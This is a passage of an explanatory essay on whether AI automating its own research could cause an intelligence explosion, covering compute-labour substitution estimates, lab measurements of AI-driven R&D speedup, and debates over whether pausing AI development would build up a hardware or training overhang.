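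The estimate of λ is suspicious, however. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, whereas economists usually expect λ to be at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The estimate is probably high because compute grew along with the number of researchers, so it includes some of compute's effect. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make *r* too high, especially since some methods help only at large scale. They also note that the estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training, which could make *r* too low.

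### Can labour replace compute?

AI researchers test most ideas by experiment, and experiments need chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added research compute to the equation and asked how easily labour can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu found that the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware depends on σ:

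- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and an explosion requires λ > β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, it requires (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research however many researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, so that new ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu thought a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

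To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and they measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. They then repeated the analysis assuming that the relevant input was the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive as the runs grew. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

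The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years. They assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, even though the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of that number.

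Even if compute is a bottleneck, progress could speed up a great deal before reaching it. A standard formula for the pace of software progress *Y*, with research compute *K* and labour *L*, is

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The formula gives the two inputs equal weight, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so ρ is negative when σ is below 1. Today's values of *K*, *L* and *Y* are set to 1, and *K* stays fixed. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and *Y* approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so unlimited labour would make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

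| ρ | σ | Pace with 5 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.1 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2.2 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 32 | no limit |

Small differences in ρ greatly affect the limit but barely affect the gain from the first fivefold increase in labour. So nobody can infer the limit from the modest speed-ups that companies have seen so far.

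Epoch AI used this reasoning to doubt that a software intelligence explosion would get far. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and Epoch AI wrote that an equally strong bottleneck in AI research would end the explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, replies that factories are a poor guide. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. These estimates cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers could also choose experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones, which has no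 obvious equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought finds it somewhat implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up progress less than 30-fold, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

Forethought also replies that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality. But if developers use the more efficient software to train larger models, near-frontier experiments take as much compute as before, so the efficiency helps only if small experiments are informative enough. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, which has reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving at the same rate. That argument is weaker if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the measured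 improvement came from a few methods that became more valuable with scale. The growth in compute could then have hidden a slowdown in new ideas.

Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion that raises effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from more compute. If so, once hardware stopped growing, software would first have to improve twice as fast as before just to keep overall progress at its old pace.

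### How fast a feedback loop can turn

Ord (2026) later showed, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that the usual equations reach infinity at a finite date only because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, somebody has to build and train each new system before it can help with the next. If this always takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each generation adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default outcome of a strong feedback loop.

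If each generation takes three months and is ten times as capable as the last, capability grows 10,000-fold in a year. A minimum time per generation keeps capability from becoming infinite, but the transition can still be fast. The minimum may also be shorter than a training run, because developers can improve the same model repeatedly with further training or better tools. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also points out that better algorithms shorten training runs.

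The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that progress might also be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can split up a problem and combine their results. This obstacle is closely related to the serial bottlenecks that Sandberg described in 2010.

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed all these obstacles in September 2026. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence, though the evidence on compute is mixed. They thought the productivity gains from AI were not yet large enough to start one but were probably getting close.

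### What AI has done to AI research so far

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude investigated how staff did them and rated its own part. The rise within six months is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentage depends on those ratings.

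We also can't tell from a share of the work how much faster the work goes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators with access to internal data tried to measure the speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures. On well-specified tasks, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic redacted most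 of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

Estimates also differ on how much extra labour would double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that it would double if staff worked about five times as fast, which agrees with the middle rows of the table. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed.

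Progress can speed up without this feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, long before AI led any noticeable share of research. Epoch AI connects that change with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how improvements either grow or fade from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, more money or compute can produce fast progress while the feedback is still fading, and feedback that has begun to grow can be too weak to notice at first.

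### A jump or fast progress?

Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) is the clearest candidate for the kind of jump that Shulman and Sandberg predicted. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's index, estimates that the model gained about eight points over one released two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about six months. It suggests that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, in which case the pace might fall back. Even at face value, the jump was equivalent to months rather than decades of ordinary progress.

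So far, AI progress looks fast but continuous. Useful but sub-human systems came first and were already using much of the available hardware, so there was no large reserve of idle machines on which to run the first system that could do research. The number of AI workers has grown along with the range of work they can do.

Even if AI automates research gradually, progress could still accelerate abruptly near the end. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the code. Suppose AI does a share *s* of research instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. If compute doesn't become the limit first, most of the acceleration comes from automating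 the last few tasks, and by then millions of copies may already be running.

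## Would a pause in AI development build up an overhang?

If automated research could accelerate so abruptly, governments or companies may want to stop development before it does. A common objection to such a pause borrows from the 2010 argument. Legal restrictions would make AI software-limited, because chips would keep improving and accumulating while nobody trained larger models. Developers could then use all of those chips at once when the pause ended.

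### Several meanings of one word

By 2023, people no longer agreed on what an overhang was. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI forecasting for AI Impacts, reported that he had asked some friends and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considered that definition useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough. He thought the best candidate for a standard meaning was a training overhang, in which developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger.

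One reader replied that this has little to do with Bostrom's original subject, the speed of events after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), and proposed two separate terms. A pre-AGI overhang exists if someone could invent an algorithm that leads to AGI before training runs reach the largest size attainable at short notice. The post-AGI overhang is the gap between the intelligence of the first AGI and the intelligence that better software could achieve with the same training compute. The hardware overhang of 2010 differs somewhat from both, because it concerns how many copies of an AI existing machines can run. In a reply to another reader, Stein-Perlman noted that people now used "overhang" less often in that older sense.

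One reader estimated that OpenAI needed about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4 but that about 8 could run it. A cap on training runs limits what developers can build. But if factories keep making chips, the number of copies of the next model that the world could run keeps rising, even if nobody lifts the cap.

### The case for going early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines to AGI and a slow takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors. Altman thought short timelines would make coordination easier. He also expected them to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang". This is very close to Sandberg's conclusion that early singularities are softer, but Altman's version also gave an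 AI company a reason to develop AGI sooner.

Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what Altman meant. One was puzzled because, if AGI arrived within a few years, developers would not yet have scaled up as far as they could, so the overhang would be large. Another explained that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader answered that "ten years" could mean either that people work on AGI for ten years and succeed, or that they stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. The argument about pauses concerns the second case, since developers who keep working can use new hardware as it arrives.

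*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang". Even people who want more caution share some of this concern. Holden Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world was far from prepared for dangerous models, but he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a partial one that temporarily banned large training runs while algorithms improved and hardware capacity grew.

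OpenAI's later conduct is hard to reconcile with Altman's argument. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that making more chips would increase the overhang Altman had said he worried about. OpenAI has since designed its own chip. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, presented the chip as part of a compute strategy that runs from data centres to consumer devices.

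More chips might still bring AGI sooner, which Altman also wanted. But suppose AGI arrives when training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency reaches a fixed level. If extra chips make that happen sooner, algorithms will have had less time to improve, so the training run must be larger. The world would then have more computing power when AGI arrives than it would have had without the extra chips. The chip plans therefore fit Altman's wish for short timelines but not the reason he gave for it.

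### What three years would add

Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for three years and then lift the ban. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If chipmakers and developers invest as much during the ban as they would have without it, the first run after the ban could be 125 (5^3) times as large as the last run before it.

That is close to an upper limit, because the supply of AI chips grows only about 2.5-fold a year. If developers kept the same share of the world's chips and trained for the same length of time, the factor over three years would be 2.5^3, or about 16. If they also stopped raising their budgets, they would gain only from cheaper computation. That gain is about 1.32-fold a year, or a factor of 2.3 over three years.

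The size of the training overhang therefore depends much more on investment during the pause than on Moore's law. Better algorithms would add to it if research on them continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts algorithmic progress at two- to sixfold a year. At that rate, three years of research would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 8 to 216. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers could not test methods that work only at large scale.

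Even a 125-fold jump would only return developers to the old trend, so powerful AI would not arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. The danger is that several years of progress might happen within months. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes the concern that safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to each level of ability.

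### Why developers might not catch up

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Stein-Perlman argued that a pause leads to faster progress later only if governments suddenly lift the restriction or developers evade it, and if developers can then catch up with the old trend. He compared a simple model in which developers jump to where they would have been without the pause with one in which they resume at the old pace and stay behind by the length of the pause. He expected the truth to lie between the two.

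One reason is that developers learn from each training run. Stein-Perlman's example is that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the same developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, which help developers make further progress. A pause would interrupt all of this. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to go from first plans to product, and that investors will probably scale up in steps, checking the returns before they spend more. Data centres built during a pause would remove part of that delay, but developers would still need to learn how to use them.

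The hardware might not accumulate either. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, and the only one for Google's specialised AI chips, so AI Impacts doubts that chips would improve as quickly if governments stopped AI development. If governments banned only training, companies would still need chips to serve customers with existing models, so demand would fall much less than if the ban covered new data centres.

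Governments could also lift the ban gradually. In the example above, a ceiling that rose fivefold a year from the old level would keep developers three years behind the trend indefinitely. A ceiling that rose tenfold a year would take about seven years to close a 125-fold gap. The political difficulty is that the government could back down, or a court could strike the policy down, and the ceiling would then disappear all at once.

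A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that caps on compute might also push developers to look harder for efficient methods, some of which would work at larger scale too. When the caps were lifted, models could then be more capable than the extra hardware alone would make them.

Whether a fast restart is worth risking depends on what people do during the pause. If progress stops for two years and then jumps, safety researchers get two extra years with today's models but little time with the next ones. Stein-Perlman thought that time late in development is more valuable, because the models are more powerful by then and researchers know better what they are dealing with. This is a reason not to rush the last stages, but it counts against an early pause only if the restart is fast.

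### Pauses in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger wrote the AI Impacts study to find out whether other technologies had advanced rapidly after a pause. He searched 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress, and the Performance Curve Database, where most of the 135 entries give costs and production over time. He looked through several hundred graphs for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. He counted an example only if something outside the technology caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

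Heninger found no good example of a pause that built up an overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which did not change from 1939 to 1947 and did not rise significantly until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to more important things, but engineers kept improving aircraft engines. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up, but it paused because the next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once. People drank less after American Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

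Heninger suggested that temporary bans tend to last, or to leave stricter rules behind. Scientists stopped recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for instance, and resumed them under strict guidelines the following year. Investors and students also take a ban as a sign that a field has no future, and they may not come back when it ends. He concluded that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, though he still considered an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

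The study is a good reason not to assume that a pause would lead to a leap, but it is weaker evidence that a leap couldn't happen. Long pauses with an outside cause are rare, so the failure to find a leap rests on few cases. Another limit, raised in a reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog, is that most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, which stops when the research stops, whereas the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which could keep getting cheaper. The land speed record is the case most like AI in this respect. The engines it depended on had a large market elsewhere, and progress was rapid for a time once they became available.

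### Shulman on when to pause

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that he would not have signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, although he supported the later statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. He thought a pause would be far more useful once AI was automating AI research. Having six months instead of two to make a system safe could then matter enormously, and clear evidence of danger would make political action easier. An early voluntary pause might use up the willingness to pause later.

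Shulman also worried that if only the most cautious companies or countries paused, the others would catch up, and a closer race would leave everyone less time for safety. He noted that the letter covered the training of large models but not the construction of chip factories and server farms. His concern was that countries outside the pause could use the time to build up their own industries, which is a problem of competition more than of an overhang. He said he might feel differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers.

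His position is compatible with the 2010 paper, but the paper's argument is a reason against pausing so late. Waiting until AI can nearly automate research makes each month of a pause more useful, but it also means the pause begins when the missing software is almost finished. If the agreement then failed, any chips added during the pause could immediately power an intelligence explosion.

### Chips, algorithms or both

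In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted at least the option of a slowdown, but they did not ask for one yet or specify whether it should cover chips, algorithms or training runs. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter and the endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic.

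OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, writing that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies share safety standards. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), Pachocki's strongest argument for still training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. In 2023, Altman's arguments for moving quickly had been coordination and a smaller overhang.

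The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, published a more specific proposal in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes this "Plan A", under which the United States and China would declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop all new training runs. After long negotiations, training would resume under joint regulation. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, and regulators could ban dangerous ones. Meanwhile, both countries would keep building data centres, partly for AI safety research.

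Plan A therefore restricts software while hardware grows. Tom Davidson criticised this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). He calculated from the plan's figures that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. In 2040 it might take a day.

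This is a more serious problem than a return to the old trend, because the explosion would be faster than if nobody had paused. It is also closer to the hardware overhang described in the 2010 paper. By the same rule, the 16-fold gap in the earlier example would shorten a one-year explosion to about eight weeks, and the 2.3-fold gap would shorten it to about seven months, though the estimate is uncertain. Davidson added that the extra compute might cause an explosion that a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent.

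As a safeguard, the plan would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival power could quickly move against them if the agreement broke down. Davidson doubted that a government would act within days, at enormous cost to its own economy. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepted that building the data centres makes sense only if this threat and the inspections are reliable and rapid scaling brings large benefits.

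The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with a complete halt, "Plan S", which it thinks could plausibly collapse within about a decade. A halt to training alone would share the problem of accumulating chips. Davidson would rather stop the production of chips and factories and let software improve slowly. This goes further than the slowing of Moore's law that Sandberg mentioned in 2010.

Limiting hardware also has drawbacks. Software is easier to steal than a data centre, so secret projects could benefit from software progress. Davidson also thought it was probably safer to make AI more capable with larger models that reason in readable text than with new designs whose reasoning people cannot follow. He was unsure which approach was safer overall, but favoured starting with limits on chips because governments could relax them later. Governments that built the data centres first and then changed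 their minds would have to destroy them.
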